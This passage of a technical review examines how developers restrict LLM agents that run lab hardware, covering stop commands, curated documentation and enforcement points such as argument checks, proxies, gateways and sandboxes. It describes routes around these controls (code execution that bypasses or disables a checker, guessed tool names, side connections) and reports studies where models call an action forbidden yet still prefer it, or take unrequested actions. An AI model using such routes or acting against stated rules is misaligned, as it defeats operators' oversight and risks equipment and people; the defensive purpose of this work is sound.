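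A more serious mismatch came from the machine's configuration file, in which the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves were swapped. The machine's emulator used the same file, so recipes that looked correct in the emulator would have opened the wrong valves on the real machine. The safety software could not detect the error. A researcher found it while preparing instructions for the agent, before its first run on the real machine. People had made this mistake, but an agent allowed to rewrite the configuration could make a similar one, and every check that relied on the file would accept it.

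The ion trap's filter records which scripts have passed its simulation and does not simulate an identical script again. If new firmware changed what a command does, an old script could remain approved while doing something different to the hardware. Wang and colleagues discuss this problem for cases where an operator tightens the limits and must then cancel the old approvals by hand. It would be sensible to cancel them after a firmware update too.

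These risks are good reasons to leave firmware updates to a person, who can choose a quiet time, keep the old version and repeat the checks afterwards. The agent can still help prepare, for example by reading the installed version and listing out-of-date devices.

### Stopping the machine safely

If developers exclude every command that could interrupt a machine, an agent that notices a fault may have no way to stop the process. Developers therefore need to distinguish between several ways of stopping, which manuals do not always name consistently. The treatments in this table are starting points, and a particular machine may need a different one.

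| Way of stopping | What it normally does | What it can leave behind | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Halts dangerous movement or removes energy as fast as possible | A half-finished job, and a machine that a person must reset | Permit if stopping at any point is safe |
| Abort | Ends the current job and runs the controller's response to a failed job | A machine that is still shutting down when the call returns | Permit, and require the agent to check the result |
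| Orderly shutdown | Takes the whole machine to rest in a planned sequence | Interrupted work for other users | Permit with approval |
| Power cut | Removes the electricity without completing the sequence | Open valves, lost data or a broken connection | Exclude |

The coating machine's abort command is a particular risk because the tool returns a reply before the 30-second shutdown finishes. A model that reads this reply as "stopped" could tell the operator that the machine is safe while it is still shutting down.

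The shutdown can also take much longer if the recipe displays a message that an operator has to dismiss. The message stays on the screen after an abort and can delay the shutdown until somebody clicks it, which could be the next morning if the agent is working alone. Recipes for unattended runs should therefore avoid such messages.

After an abort, the agent needs to read the machine's state again, but it can't rely on the list of active alarms because alarms stay there until an operator resets them. During one failed run, the power-supply reading was also out of date, so the agent could not see that the supplies were delivering no voltage. A developer could write a stop tool that waits for the shutdown to finish, compares several readings, and reports failure if they disagree or the wait is too long.

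Pausing is not a safe substitute on this machine. Nobody has defined a safe holding state for it, so when a fault pauses a recipe, the machine closes no valves, and gas can keep flowing while the model selects its next action.

The agent had to decide several times whether to abort a paused recipe or retry the step. On its first attempt with the real machine, the recipe paused because a power supply rejected a setting name. Nothing had reached the sample, and the agent aborted the run. In five later runs, the recipe paused at its first pressure setting, and each time the agent retried the step successfully. Without the abort command, the first recipe would have stayed paused until a person intervened. Aborting at every pause, however, would have ended five runs that the agent was able to finish.

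The abort tool has the same access level as the tool that starts a recipe, so any agent that can start a run can also end it. An agent with read-only access can see a fault but has to call a person. While a recipe is running, the control program rejects direct commands to individual devices, even from an agent with the highest access level, so no agent can switch off one power supply and leave the others on.

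A run that reaches its last step may still leave the machine in the wrong state. One recipe finished with a vacuum valve almost closed because the agent's instructions gave the wrong target for releasing it, and a researcher had to open the valve by hand. It is therefore worth checking the machine's state after a normal run, as well as after an abort.

An emergency stop raises a different problem because it has to be fast. In *LLMind 2.0*, each warehouse robot's agent can call an emergency stop function, as well as functions for moving, docking and taking pictures. The agent handles one request at a time and waits for the current function to return or time out before starting the next. If a stop request were sent this way, it would have to wait while the robot kept moving. The queue also holds only one request, so a newer instruction could replace the stop before the robot received it.

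A stop command for an agent should bypass such a queue. Even then, a language model may need several seconds to read a measurement and write a reply, which is too slow to protect a person standing near a robot. That protection has to come from a physical stop button, a sensor or an interlock that works without the agent. The agent's stop command is useful for slower problems, such as a coating run that did not start properly.

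### When installing firmware is the agent's job

In *LoopHIL*, the test bench for wireless devices, the agent has to install firmware for the two hardest of the four tasks. It writes a program for a small tag, which sends data by reflecting a steady radio signal in a pattern, then compiles the program and installs it through a tool. Both tasks would be impossible if the list of allowed actions left out firmware installation.

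The bench is designed to make bad firmware easy to correct. Each programmable board is wired to a debug probe, which can load a new program even when the old one does not run, and the bench is reset at the start of every run. Nobody depends on the tag in service, so a failed program wastes a few minutes of testing.

One agent tried to reduce the tag's power consumption by changing how the tag prepared its data. The receiver stopped decoding the packets, so the agent used a probe and a spare copy of the firmware to restore the earlier version. Without these, the same experiment on a device in the field might have required a visit from a technician.

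The researchers tested six models on the four tasks, first with ordinary coding tools and the hardware attached, then with *LoopHIL*'s own tools. The models completed 13 of 24 runs with the ordinary tools and 19 of 24 with *LoopHIL*'s. On the hardest task, the number of successful models rose from one to five. The agents could install firmware in both conditions, so the comparison does not measure the value of that permission. However, it shows that agents allowed to install firmware, which is normally excluded, can still benefit from a restricted set of tools.

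Radio transmission is the serious hazard on this bench because it can break the law or interfere with other equipment. With ordinary tools, some agents transmitted at up to 19 decibels above the requested power, or about 80 times as much. *LoopHIL* checks power, frequency and transmission time in code before a command reaches a device, and every run with its tools used the requested power.

The software calculates the tag's expected emissions from the settings that its firmware declares. A programming error could make the tag behave differently from those settings, so the bench also measures the actual signal with a spectrum analyser. A developer who lets an agent install firmware elsewhere would need a similar measurement of what the new program does and a reliable way to restore the old one.

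## What the agent is told about the device: curated summaries and full documentation

An agent that may set the voltage ranges of the vibration board in *OASIS-ERIS* needs to know that the board offers five ranges, from ±2.5 to ±12.5 volts, and which one suits the sensor on the test rig. The ranges are listed in the board's documentation, but the right one for the sensor may be recorded only in a laboratory notebook or someone's memory. After choosing which commands the agent may issue, a developer must therefore also choose what to tell it about the device.

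A developer can give the agent the device's full documentation or replace it with a *curated summary*, a short description written or generated for the agent. A summary keeps useful facts from getting lost among hundreds of pages on functions the agent will never call. It can also act as a restriction, because an agent that has never seen the instructions for a factory calibration is less likely to attempt one. These aims can conflict when a warning about a dangerous function is relevant to the agent's work, because a developer who wants to hide the function would leave the warning out.

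### What long documentation costs

A model's context window limits how much text it can consider at a time. According to *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), the Model Context Protocol does not specify how much of a tool's description or output must go into this window, and existing software usually includes all of it. This leaves less room for the user's request and the model's reasoning, and an agent connected to many tool servers can run out of room before it finishes its task.

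The model may also receive only part of a long text. During one run of the coating machine in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, the agent software saved a large tool result to a file and passed the model only a short preview. The agent's file tools were off, so it could not open the file and continued with the preview. Anyone who supplies a long reference through a tool should check that all of it arrives.

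The problem grows when one model coordinates many machines. The first version of LLMind put every device's handbook in the prompt of a central model, which wrote the control programs for all the devices. When the developers increased the number of robots in a simulated warehouse from one to five, the model produced correct programs less often and took longer. It also had more programs to write, so the handbooks may not have been the main cause. In *LLMind 2.0*, the central model receives only each function's name, inputs, outputs and purpose. A smaller model for each device then retrieves the part of the programming guide that covers the function it is about to use.

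Which information is relevant also depends on the model's existing knowledge. Models that write code for specialised software often invent functions or misuse parameters. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) describes a method that measures a model's knowledge of a programming library and uses the result to select documentation for the right version. The same approach would suit instruments. A model probably needs no explanation of `*IDN?`, but it needs the valve names of a machine that exists in only one laboratory.

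### Four ways to supply the information

| Form | What the model reads | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole manual in the prompt | Everything, at every request | The model does not have to search | High cost, and instructions for excluded commands come with the rest |
| Search over the manual | The passages that a search returns | Works for very long documentation | Useless if the agent does not search |
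| Curated summary in the prompt | A short text about this particular device | The chosen facts are always in view | Somebody has to choose the facts and keep them current |
| Tool descriptions | A few sentences attached to each tool | Covers the action list and nothing else | Little room to explain how parts of the machine affect one another |

Developers often combine these forms. Wall and colleagues' electron microscope agent has tool descriptions and one short text about the microscope. The text includes local calibration facts (for example, camera length index 6 means 105 mm) and instructions on when to refocus and how to take a tilt series, a set of images at successive stage angles. The model had inconsistently applied words such as "tilt" and "rotation" to the microscope's settings, and a little explanation reduced the confusion. Wall and colleagues did not need a search system for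 their experiments, but they suggest a later version could include instrument manuals and common procedures.

Du and colleagues recommend tools that hide low-level steps. Such tools also need less explanation, because the agent does not have to learn how the shutter and detector work together.

The wording of tool descriptions matters because the model cannot see the code behind a tool. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,449 gave wrong meanings for parameters and 3,093 did not describe what a tool returns. When they altered descriptions in controlled tests, changes to the description's accuracy and its explanation of the tool's purpose had the largest effect on which tool a model selected. A wrong parameter meaning could do more harm on a machine than in the calendar and weather services that many public servers connect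 to, because a speed in the wrong unit can break something.

Laboratory agents have searched documentation almost from the start. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) describes the system later named Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to run chemistry experiments on a liquid-handling robot. The prompt included the "Getting Started" page of the robot's documentation, and the agent could search the rest for the sections closest in meaning to its question. One experiment needed a heater-shaker module released after GPT-4's training data was collected. The agent's first program used the wrong name for the module, but the agent corrected the name after consulting the documentation, and the program then ran successfully.

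### The whole manual in the prompt

Olowe and Chitnis (2025), in *TMIQ*, tested how having the full programming manual affects a model's ability to give the right command. They wrote 101 questions about a Keysight oscilloscope, each with one SCPI command as its answer. The models answered the questions once with no information about the oscilloscope's commands and once with the complete manual in the context window. They counted how often a model gave exactly the right command and used a second score to give partial credit for near misses.

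Exact-match scores ranged from about 56% to 73%, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o did best. Olowe and Chitnis report that the models had a limited understanding of the commands without the manual but did remarkably well with it. Providing the manual also made the test much slower and more expensive, because the models had to process far more text.

The result is good evidence that a model can find the right command in a long document. But *TMIQ* tested older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and its main results table is dated September 2024. Current models are much more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to how many commands a model would get right today, with or without a manual.

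The questions also favour a manual, since each has one correct command and the manual contains it. An agent at a bench has to decide whether a command makes sense for the current sample and settings, which a programming manual rarely explains. Olowe and Chitnis describe the helpful context as sparse information about all the commands with a description of what each one does. A much shorter command list might provide the same information, but they did not test one.

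Another disadvantage of the full manual is that the model can use it to find commands the developer has excluded, such as reset, as easily as permitted ones, such as the command for measuring voltage.

### A curated text for an air-handling plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) compared several forms of documentation on a real test plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies the very dry air that industrial dry rooms require. A rotor containing a moisture-absorbing material dries the air, and a programmable logic controller runs the equipment. Several research groups use the plant every day.

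Joo and Kim describe the plant in what they call an *ontology tower*. An ontology is a formal description of things and the relations between them, and this one covers a single plant in detail. Its 162 entries include 42 tags (the named measurements and settings in the control system), 34 assumptions, 16 calculated quantities and 24 pieces of operating knowledge.

Software turns the plant's descriptive records into a text of about 45,000 characters, which goes into the agent's prompt. The text covers each sensor's identity and known faults, how the machines affect one another, what they do automatically and the range each setting should stay within. It also contains the 24 pieces of operating knowledge, such as the warning that a status flag can show normal operation while the drying unit is behaving abnormally. The text omits the calculated quantities, so the experiment does not show whether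 including them would help.

The agents worked on nine tasks that replayed the plant's records. They had read-only tools and could see only data from before the time of the task. In five tasks, they interpreted readings on the plant's display, such as a humidity reading whose label suggests the wrong location. In the other four, they diagnosed real incidents. In one incident, the drying unit's own automatic control had stopped it twice outside its schedule, which looked like a fault.

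For each task, Joo and Kim measured how often the agents avoided the most plausible mistake of this kind. They also scored each answer by the share of correct points it contained. They tested four open-weight models, which a plant can run on its own computers. The models ranged from 9 billion to about 750 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

In the barest version of the tasks, the agents received only controller addresses and raw numbers. Adding tag names, units and quality flags had the largest effect. With these, the agents avoided the most likely mistake 60.5% of the time, up 54.6 percentage points. Adding the curated text raised that rate another 19.8 points, to 80.2% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 3.0 to 38.4 points). The average score for correct points rose from 0.566 to 0.777.

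Almost all of the gain came from three tasks whose answers were in the text, where the avoidance rate rose by 45 to 70 points. In four other tasks, the agents already avoided the mistake every time with tag names alone. The last two tasks concerned incidents whose lessons the text did not include, and their rates changed by +13 and −3 points. The experiment therefore shows that the models used the facts they received, but it gives little reason to think that a good summary also helps with problems its writer did not foresee.

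With the text, the smallest model's score rose about as much as the largest one's. It reached 0.737, above the 0.672 the largest model scored without the text. This matters for plants that keep their data on site and can run only a small model.

### The same knowledge in other forms

Joo and Kim also supplied the knowledge in four other ways. The table gives the average score for correct points.

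| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-9B | gemma-4-31B-it | EXAONE-4.5-33B | GLM-5.2 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated text in the prompt | 0.737 | 0.765 | 0.712 | 0.891 | 0.777 |
| The same text with its sentences shuffled | 0.666 | 0.669 | 0.556 | 0.848 | 0.685 |
| The whole tower as structured data in the prompt | 0.673 | 0.698 | 0.594 | 0.900 | 0.717 |
| The tower behind query tools | 0.407 | 0.737 | 0.486 | 0.911 | 0.638 |
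| The plant's documents behind a search tool | 0.538 | 0.578 | 0.493 | 0.771 | 0.597 |

The searchable documents contained more than the curated text, yet agents that had them scored only slightly above the 0.566 average for agents given only tag names. They called the search tool in 21 of 108 trials, so the comparison mostly measures whether agents look things up. It does not measure how they would perform with the same documents directly in the prompt, which would be difficult to arrange here because the plant's journal and documents run to about 1.5 million characters.

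The query tools let an agent look up one entry in the tower and follow its links. Results varied widely between models. GLM-5.2, the largest, used the tools in every trial, about 16 times on average, and did as well as it did with the text. EXAONE-4.5-33B used them in 2 of 27 trials. Qwen3.5-9B usually called them but returned no answer in 13 of its 27 trials.

Written procedures made little difference. When Joo and Kim added summaries of six operating workflows to the curated text, the average score fell by 0.025. They also tried the full workflow texts in place of the summaries and plotted the result, but draw no conclusion from it. All nine tasks involved reading or diagnosis, so they are a poor test of whether an agent needs the full texts to carry out a procedure.

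Joo and Kim registered three hypotheses before the evaluation. They expected the curated text to help agents avoid the most likely mistake, larger models to gain more from it, and records of the same incident to improve diagnosis. The results supported only the first. They also registered the trials with searchable documents, shuffled text and full workflow texts, but without hypotheses, so those comparisons are exploratory. They added the structured data and query tools later.

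Even for the supported hypothesis, the evidence has weaknesses. Joo and Kim revised their rules for recognising the most likely mistakes once. Under the registered rules, the avoidance rate rose from 69.8% to 84.2%, a gain of 14.4 points instead of the 19.8 found under the revised rules. The statistical evidence is also much weaker if the analysis allows the gain to vary between tasks, as it clearly did. Another language model graded the answers, and a second grading model mostly agreed with it. The first author checked only seven trials, and his agreement with the two models fell just below the threshold set in advance.

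### Knowledge that the agent has to look up

The plant's operators record incidents and repairs in a journal. In a separate experiment, Joo and Kim tested whether agents would use a lesson from it. For each of the four incidents, they gave the agent the relevant lesson in the curated text, as the original journal entry in the prompt, or only in the searchable journal.

Two of the lessons were already in the plant's curated text. When Joo and Kim removed them and left only the journal entries, the average score fell from 0.885 to 0.642 on one task and from 1.019 to 0.856 on the other (a bonus point allowed scores slightly above 1). Agents still avoided the most likely mistake but missed details, such as the fact that switching the drying unit from automatic to manual mode stops an abnormal oscillation. They called the search tool in 4 of these 24 trials and found the decisive sentence in 3,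 all with the largest model. Putting the same entries in the prompt brought the scores back up to 0.922 and 1.023.

The other two lessons had never entered the curated text. Adding them to it raised the scores by 0.20 and 0.08 compared with leaving them in the journal, and putting the original journal entries in the prompt raised the scores slightly more. But Joo and Kim chose the right entry for each incident in advance. An operator facing a new fault does not know which entry applies, and nobody can put the whole journal in the prompt.

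Coding agents in *CodeCompass* (2026) similarly ignored a tool for finding related parts of a program in 51 of 88 trials (58%). Their average score was 80.2% in those trials and 99.5% when they used the tool. The agents chose when to use it, so some of this difference may come from the tasks. A better-structured prompt made them use the tool more often on the tasks that needed it, but not on another group of tasks for which the developers had also intended it.

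A developer should therefore put the facts the agent must not miss in the prompt itself. For the rest, she can have the agent software search the documentation before every task, so the agent does not have to decide whether to look. She should also check the logs to see whether the agent opens the documents it has, because newer models may be better at this than the ones Joo and Kim tested.

### Leaving dangerous functions out of the documentation

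AILA, the atomic force microscope agent, never receives the documentation for critical operations such as factory calibrations. To exclude it, Mandal and colleagues went through the documentation by hand and collected only the code needed for experiments.

They divided this code into pieces of up to 1,000 characters. Each piece loads Python libraries, connects to the microscope's software and performs one operation. When AILA receives a task, it retrieves relevant pieces and uses them to write its own program. AILA is also prompted to keep to the documentation it has.

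This probably prevents some accidents. Models tend to use what they are given, as the Korean experiment shows, and a search for an ordinary adjustment could easily return the code for a factory calibration if that code were in the collection.

But the critical functions remain in the microscope's software, and AILA's execution tool runs whatever Python code the model writes, directly on the local computer. Omitting the documentation for a calibration function therefore does not block a correct call to it.

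A model may know such a call from its training data, especially if the manufacturer has published its library and examples online. Boiko and colleagues recognised in 2023 that GPT-4's prior knowledge of their equipment could have influenced their earlier experiments. In *RF Instrument Agent (RFIA)* (Li and Fan, 2026), the 2026 model MiniMax-M2.7 wrote SCPI commands for a network analyser, an instrument that tests radio-frequency components, without the system's verified procedures or safety rules. Li and Fan checked the commands without sending them to the instrument, and those for eight tasks were usable as written. Li and Fan present this as a poor result, but eight is far too many if a developer is relying on the model not to know the commands.

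A model might also discover a function it has never seen. Python lets a program list the functions in a library it has loaded, and every piece of AILA's documentation includes the code that loads the library. If a program fails, AILA receives the error message and can revise the code up to 20 times. Mandal and colleagues do not report testing whether a model could reach a critical operation this way. They did observe models taking unrequested actions, which they call "sleepwalking", and suggest that the models may have been acting from memory instead of following instructions.

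Withholding documentation is therefore useful for reducing mistakes, but an excluded command still needs something outside the model that refuses it.

Leaving a subject out of the summary entirely can also cause problems. If a misaligned laser is spoiling the images, an agent that knows nothing about laser alignment may keep adjusting other settings. A better summary would leave out the code but say that misalignment can spoil images and that a technician has to fix it.

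The summary should also list the settings the agent may change. In live tests at the Korean plant, Joo and Kim did not tell the agents which setting each run allowed. The agents tried 11 times to change the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature, and a safety layer blocked each attempt.

### How summaries go out of date

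A device summary can become outdated within a month if a sensor drifts, an engineer replaces a part or new firmware changes a default value. An agent usually has no reason to doubt the old text.

For example, the coating machine's agent received deposition rates, the speeds at which the machine lays down each material, from the laboratory's earlier runs. But carbon was now building up about 30% faster than the recorded rate. The agent calculated its layer times from the old rate, and the layer pairs in its first two mirrors were about 20% too thick. After the researchers gave it measurements of those mirrors, it corrected the times, and the next two mirrors came within 2.3% and 0.8% of the target.

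The machine could not have supplied the current rates, because nobody knew them before measuring the mirrors. But it can supply an up-to-date reference for its own recipe language, which the agent reads at run time. A fixed manual would be less reliable because some commands depend on how the machine is set up. For example, the command that waits for a certain pressure takes a target and a time limit, and on some configurations it also needs the name of the sensor.

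*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* overstates the case when it describes this reference as unable to drift from the machine, because the reference still gave the wrong kind of argument for the shutter command. The swapped gas-valve labels were in the machine's own configuration, so reading them directly from the machine would have repeated the error. Live connections can also return old text, as when a long-running connection to the laboratory's electronic notebook kept supplying entries from before somebody had corrected them.

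Joo and Kim's approach makes some outdated facts easier to find. The tower records each assumption as a separate entry, linked to the calculations that rely on it. If someone measures the atmospheric pressure and finds that the assumed 1013 hPa is wrong, the links show which four quantities need recalculating. The software is also supposed to include new lessons from the journal each time it rebuilds the tower. This still depends on people, since the operators had never added the lessons from two of the four incidents to the plant's descriptive files.

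In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, which generates a summary of a device from its driver, the software that lets a computer communicate with the device. Users describe the device in ordinary language in the driver's tags, either by writing the text themselves or by answering an agent's questions. The tags can include facts missing from the control code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses this information to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. Drivers for different devices produce the same kind of file, so an agent can use unfamiliar equipment without anyone writing a new guide for it.

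Anthropic says this file gives the agent everything it needs to operate the device. Its announcement does not include a test of how accurate or complete the files are, and one of its examples suggests they may not be enough. Claude treated errors caused by foam in protein samples as software bugs, and researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to explain the cause. A laboratory could add this information to the tags, but only after someone had discovered the problem.

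Generating the file automatically also does not keep the tags up to date. If a laboratory fits a heavier gripper to a robot arm and nobody changes the tag, the driver will produce a new file with the old weight. Whoever changes the equipment should therefore update the description at the same time, and have a second person check it against the machine before the agent uses it again.

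## Where a forbidden command is stopped

An agent can still send a command whose documentation has been withheld, so something has to refuse it. An *enforcement point* is a place in the chain from model to hardware where a forbidden command stops. The table lists seven, in that order. Each guarantee in the table holds only if the check works correctly.

| Enforcement point | What it can guarantee | What can get past it |
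|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing, though it makes a forbidden command less likely | Any command the model writes |
| Tool missing from the menu | The model does not receive the tool's description | A guessed tool name, or a broader tool with the same effect |
| Argument check | No call with a value outside the limits goes on to the device | A wrong value inside the limits |
| Proxy in front of the tools | No call to an unlisted tool reaches the tool server | Anything that takes another route |
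| Gateway in the control network | No write from the agent's computer to an unlisted variable, whatever software sends it | A write that another computer makes for the agent |
| Permissions in the control application | No operation above the access level of the agent's key | A harmful operation within that level |
| Interlock in the equipment | The dangerous action it covers does not happen, whoever requests it | Any danger it does not cover |

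### A rule in the prompt

The simplest restriction is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "never restart the core device". A developer might try to strengthen it by telling the model to judge every action before taking it. This helps only if the model acts on its judgment. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do so in *Says Block, Still Acts*, using Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2, three open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters.

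The researchers wrote 240 scenarios about software repositories, data handling and access rights. Each gave the model a task, some facts, a set of tools and a policy forbidding an action that was technically possible. In one form of each scenario, the model had to label the action ALLOW or BLOCK. In the other, it had to choose the next tool call, and the researchers compared the probability it gave the forbidden call with the probabilities of the alternatives.

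Of the 60 scenarios held out for testing, there were 16 in which Qwen labelled the action BLOCK but still preferred to take it. Mistral did the same in 35 and Gemma in all 60.

The information needed to tell permitted from forbidden actions was still present in the model when it chose a tool call. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the model no longer represents the rule at that point. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of action apart using the model's internal activity while it was judging them, then applied the classifier to the activity while the model was choosing a tool call. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier's best scores were 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral.

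The researchers next pushed the models' internal activity in the direction that favours the label BLOCK. This reliably changed the label but hardly changed the choice of action. At every strength they tried, the effect on the action was less than 11% of the effect of pushing in a direction derived from the action choice itself. At the standard strength, it was between 1.0% and 3.6%. In these models, the label and the choice seem to depend on largely separate internal processes.

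A written rule still has some value. When the researchers put the verdict BLOCK in the prompt just before each model chose an action, all three models shifted strongly away from the forbidden call.

The scenarios did not involve physical equipment, the models are much weaker than the best current ones, and the researchers scored preferences among fixed options instead of letting an agent act, so the figures are a poor estimate of how often a laboratory agent would break a rule. They do show that a model can correctly call a command forbidden and still be inclined to send it. A developer who wants a model to review commands should have ordinary software withhold the command when the model's verdict is BLOCK.

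The reviewing model can also be wrong or misled. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) point out that nothing in the tokens a model receives proves where a sentence came from. They argue that any filter that judges only by content, including a second language model that reads the same text, can be fooled.

Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. Filters for suspicious words reduced the attacks, but the dependable remedy was to send commands and data through separate channels. Bhattarai and Vu claim that training cannot rule out a successful attack on an agent, not that every agent will be attacked successfully.

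### The tool menu and the argument check

A developer can remove a forbidden tool from the list the model receives. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) describes a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, that does this by role. Each tool has one or more tags, the agent presents a credential that contains its role, and a policy file lists the tags each role may use. The proxy returns only the matching tools.

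The proxy checks the role again when the agent calls a tool, and this second check stops forbidden commands. Without it, an agent could still use a tool removed from its list by sending the tool's name, which the model might invent or copy from text that an attacker planted. Shortening the list of tools helps the model choose well, but it doesn't block a call.

Who controls the list also matters. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes an agent intended to use Google's tool servers for e-mail, calendars and files. Connecting to a server normally makes all its tools available, including any that can delete a mailbox. The agent's software therefore verifies the server's signed credentials and then permits only a fixed list of that server's tools. A laboratory that connects to a manufacturer's tool server could protect itself in the same way.

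An argument check runs after the agent chooses a tool. In simulation, the server built by dos Reis and Dravid refused a 95° tilt, and the agent reported the refusal and suggested an angle within the allowed range. The check depends only on the number, so rephrasing the request would not have changed the result.

An argument can also contain a whole command, as in Juniper's command tool, so the blocklist on that server checks arguments.

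### What a fixed checker can guarantee

Bhattarai and Vu also state a guarantee for checks outside the model. They start with a finite set *A* of actions, each with typed parameters. A function σ takes an action, its parameters and the context, such as who is asking, and returns one of two answers:

σ(*a*, *params*, *ctx*) ∈ {allow, deny}

The model proposes an action from the set *A*, and a program that contains no language model computes σ for that action. If σ returns "allow", a trusted adapter turns the proposal into a tool call, so the model never writes the call itself. By the theorem, no sequence of model outputs can then execute an action that is outside *A* or for which σ returns "deny".

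This follows almost directly from the definitions. Its practical value depends on whether a real system meets these premises:

- **The checker is deterministic.** The same action, parameters and context always produce the same answer.
- **The checker contains no language model.** Persuasive text therefore cannot change its answer.
- **The implementation is correct.** This includes the program that reads the proposal, the rules and the adapter that produces the tool call.
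- **Every action passes through the checker.** Security engineers call this *complete mediation*. The agent must have no other route to the device.

A mistake in the adapter can make the guarantee worthless even when the rules are right. Because the coating machine's valve labels were swapped, for example, a perfect checker could have approved a command for argon that released nitrogen. Errors in the context can do similar damage. If a rule permits a command only when a power supply is off, the checker needs an up-to-date reading from that supply.

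The theorem concerns permission, so it does not rule out harm from permitted actions. Bhattarai and Vu note that a user with permission to send e-mail can still send a harmful message. Likewise, an agent with permission to move a stage can move it at the wrong moment.

The proposed targets for a good system are to execute no forbidden calls in attack tests, wrongly block fewer than 5% of legitimate calls, and take less than 50 milliseconds for a typical decision. The speed target, at least, seems easy to reach, since checking a fixed rule takes far less computation than generating the model's reply.

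### Other routes to the device

Complete mediation is the hardest premise to meet, and a tool that runs general code on the control computer usually violates it. Suppose a microscope's tool server enforces a strict action list, but the agent can also run Python on the same computer. A Python program can load the manufacturer's library and send a forbidden command directly to the microscope, bypassing the checker. Depending on its account's permissions, the program might also be able to change the checker's rules, read the tool server's password or stop the checker.

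AILA, the atomic force microscope agent, runs its Python directly on the local computer, so checking the names of its tools would guarantee very little. Bhattarai and Vu say that developers can extend the set *A* to cover any legitimate use, but not unrestricted execution. A single entry in *A* for "run this program" could have the effect of every command the device accepts.

Every MCP tool call uses the same type of message, so the agent software can conveniently check them all in one place. But *Governed MCP* (2026) points out that the protocol does not require the software to run a safety check before a call. An agent that gains control of the software's process can also skip any check inside it.

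An agent may also be able to operate a device that has no programming interface. *The Agentic AI Kerr Lab* (Leutner, Zhou et al., 2026) describes an agent at the University of Mainz that operates a microscope for imaging magnetic patterns. The system records a researcher's mouse and keyboard input in the manufacturer's program, then modifies and replays it as the agent requests. An agent with general control of the desktop could presumably click the same buttons without going through this system.

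The Mainz system also lets an agent write code without giving it unrestricted access to the hardware. The agent's programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the outside. Their requests to the microscope go through the same fixed policy as the agent's direct requests. The policy limits settings, step sizes, waiting times and pulse lengths. A separate policy determines who may use the measuring instruments. Leutner and colleagues describe the system as work in progress. Their demonstrations show that an agent can carry out real experiments under such a policy, but do not test whether the policy withstands an attack.

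Du and colleagues recommend running agent-written code under a separate account with few permissions. On Linux, a program called Bubblewrap can restrict that code to selected files. They also recommend limiting the code's network access to approved services and keeping passwords in the services that need them. A mistake in the sandbox's configuration could reopen a route to the instrument, so they advise treating that configuration as security-critical code.

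Existing connections can break complete mediation even if the agent cannot run code. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) describes a proxy on the connection that suppliers use to reach an old programmable logic controller, which accepts commands in Modbus, a common industrial protocol. If the proxy cannot interpret a message or reach the controller, it closes the connection and lets nothing through. But some sessions reach the controller without passing through the proxy, so the requirement to authenticate every source of commands is only partly met. A developer who installs such a proxy for an agent would need to find and close any routes around it, at least for the agent's computer.

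### The Advanced Photon Source's proposed gateway

Du and colleagues propose a gateway between the agent's computer and EPICS, the facility's control system, to keep the agent's scripts from connecting to EPICS directly. A written rule against direct connections would depend on the model following it. Facility staff would give the gateway a list of the process variables that agents may use. Every variable would be read-only by default, and the gateway would permit writing only to those that a particular workflow needs.

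To focus the optics on the nanoprobe, for example, the workflow moves a lens called a zone plate, takes an image and repeats until the image is sharp. Under the proposal, the gateway could permit writes to the zone plate's motor and to the variables needed for taking an image. The agent could read a temperature or magnet current on the list but not change it. It could not read or write any variable that was not on the list.

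The same restriction would apply to an MCP tool, a script and a program the agent had just written, because all their requests would have to cross the gateway. Changing the agent's code or installing new agent software would not remove the restriction. The facility could also record the agent's requests separately from those of human users and limit how many the agent sends per second. For these reasons, Du and colleagues consider the gateway the most robust place to separate reading from writing, with the checks in the tools as a second layer.

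The proposal depends on the agent's computer having no other connection to the control network. A second network cable or a login on another machine would let the agent bypass the restrictions. Staff would also have to open write access for each workflow and remember to close it afterwards, or the list of permitted writes would gradually grow to cover every past task.

The gateway may not stop a forbidden command when another program writes on the agent's behalf. The tool server BAIT MCP opens no EPICS connections and instead sends requests to a queue server, which operates the instrument. If that queue server is on the far side of the gateway, the agent's writes never cross the gateway, and the facility would have to restrict the agent in the queue server's permissions. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes the same problem in MCP systems generally, where the system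 behind a tool server checks the server's identity but has no information about which agent made the request.

The queue server rejects requests to change a device while a scan is running, but only if they come through the queue. It cannot stop a person at another terminal from typing a `caput` command, or a second program from moving the same motor.

The facility's accelerator already has a similar restriction at a different point. Agents there use a platform called Osprey, which checks each call before it reaches the hardware. The accelerator has a few million control channels, and every X-ray instrument depends on it, so the staff cannot give an agent a separate part of the machine. Most of the agents' work is read-only. Where Osprey permits writing, it checks each request against a list of allowed channels and a limit for each channel. Du and colleagues report that agents currently change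 settings only during well-defined measurements, such as a magnet scan in the injector. Osprey is a stronger precedent than the gateway because it is in use, but it checks only the calls that go through it.

### The coating machine's access levels

In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, the restrictions are in the control application, the program that already operates the machine for its human users. A separate program, the bridge, forwards the agent's MCP calls to it and has no permissions beyond those of the key it presents. The 17 tools fall into three tiers:

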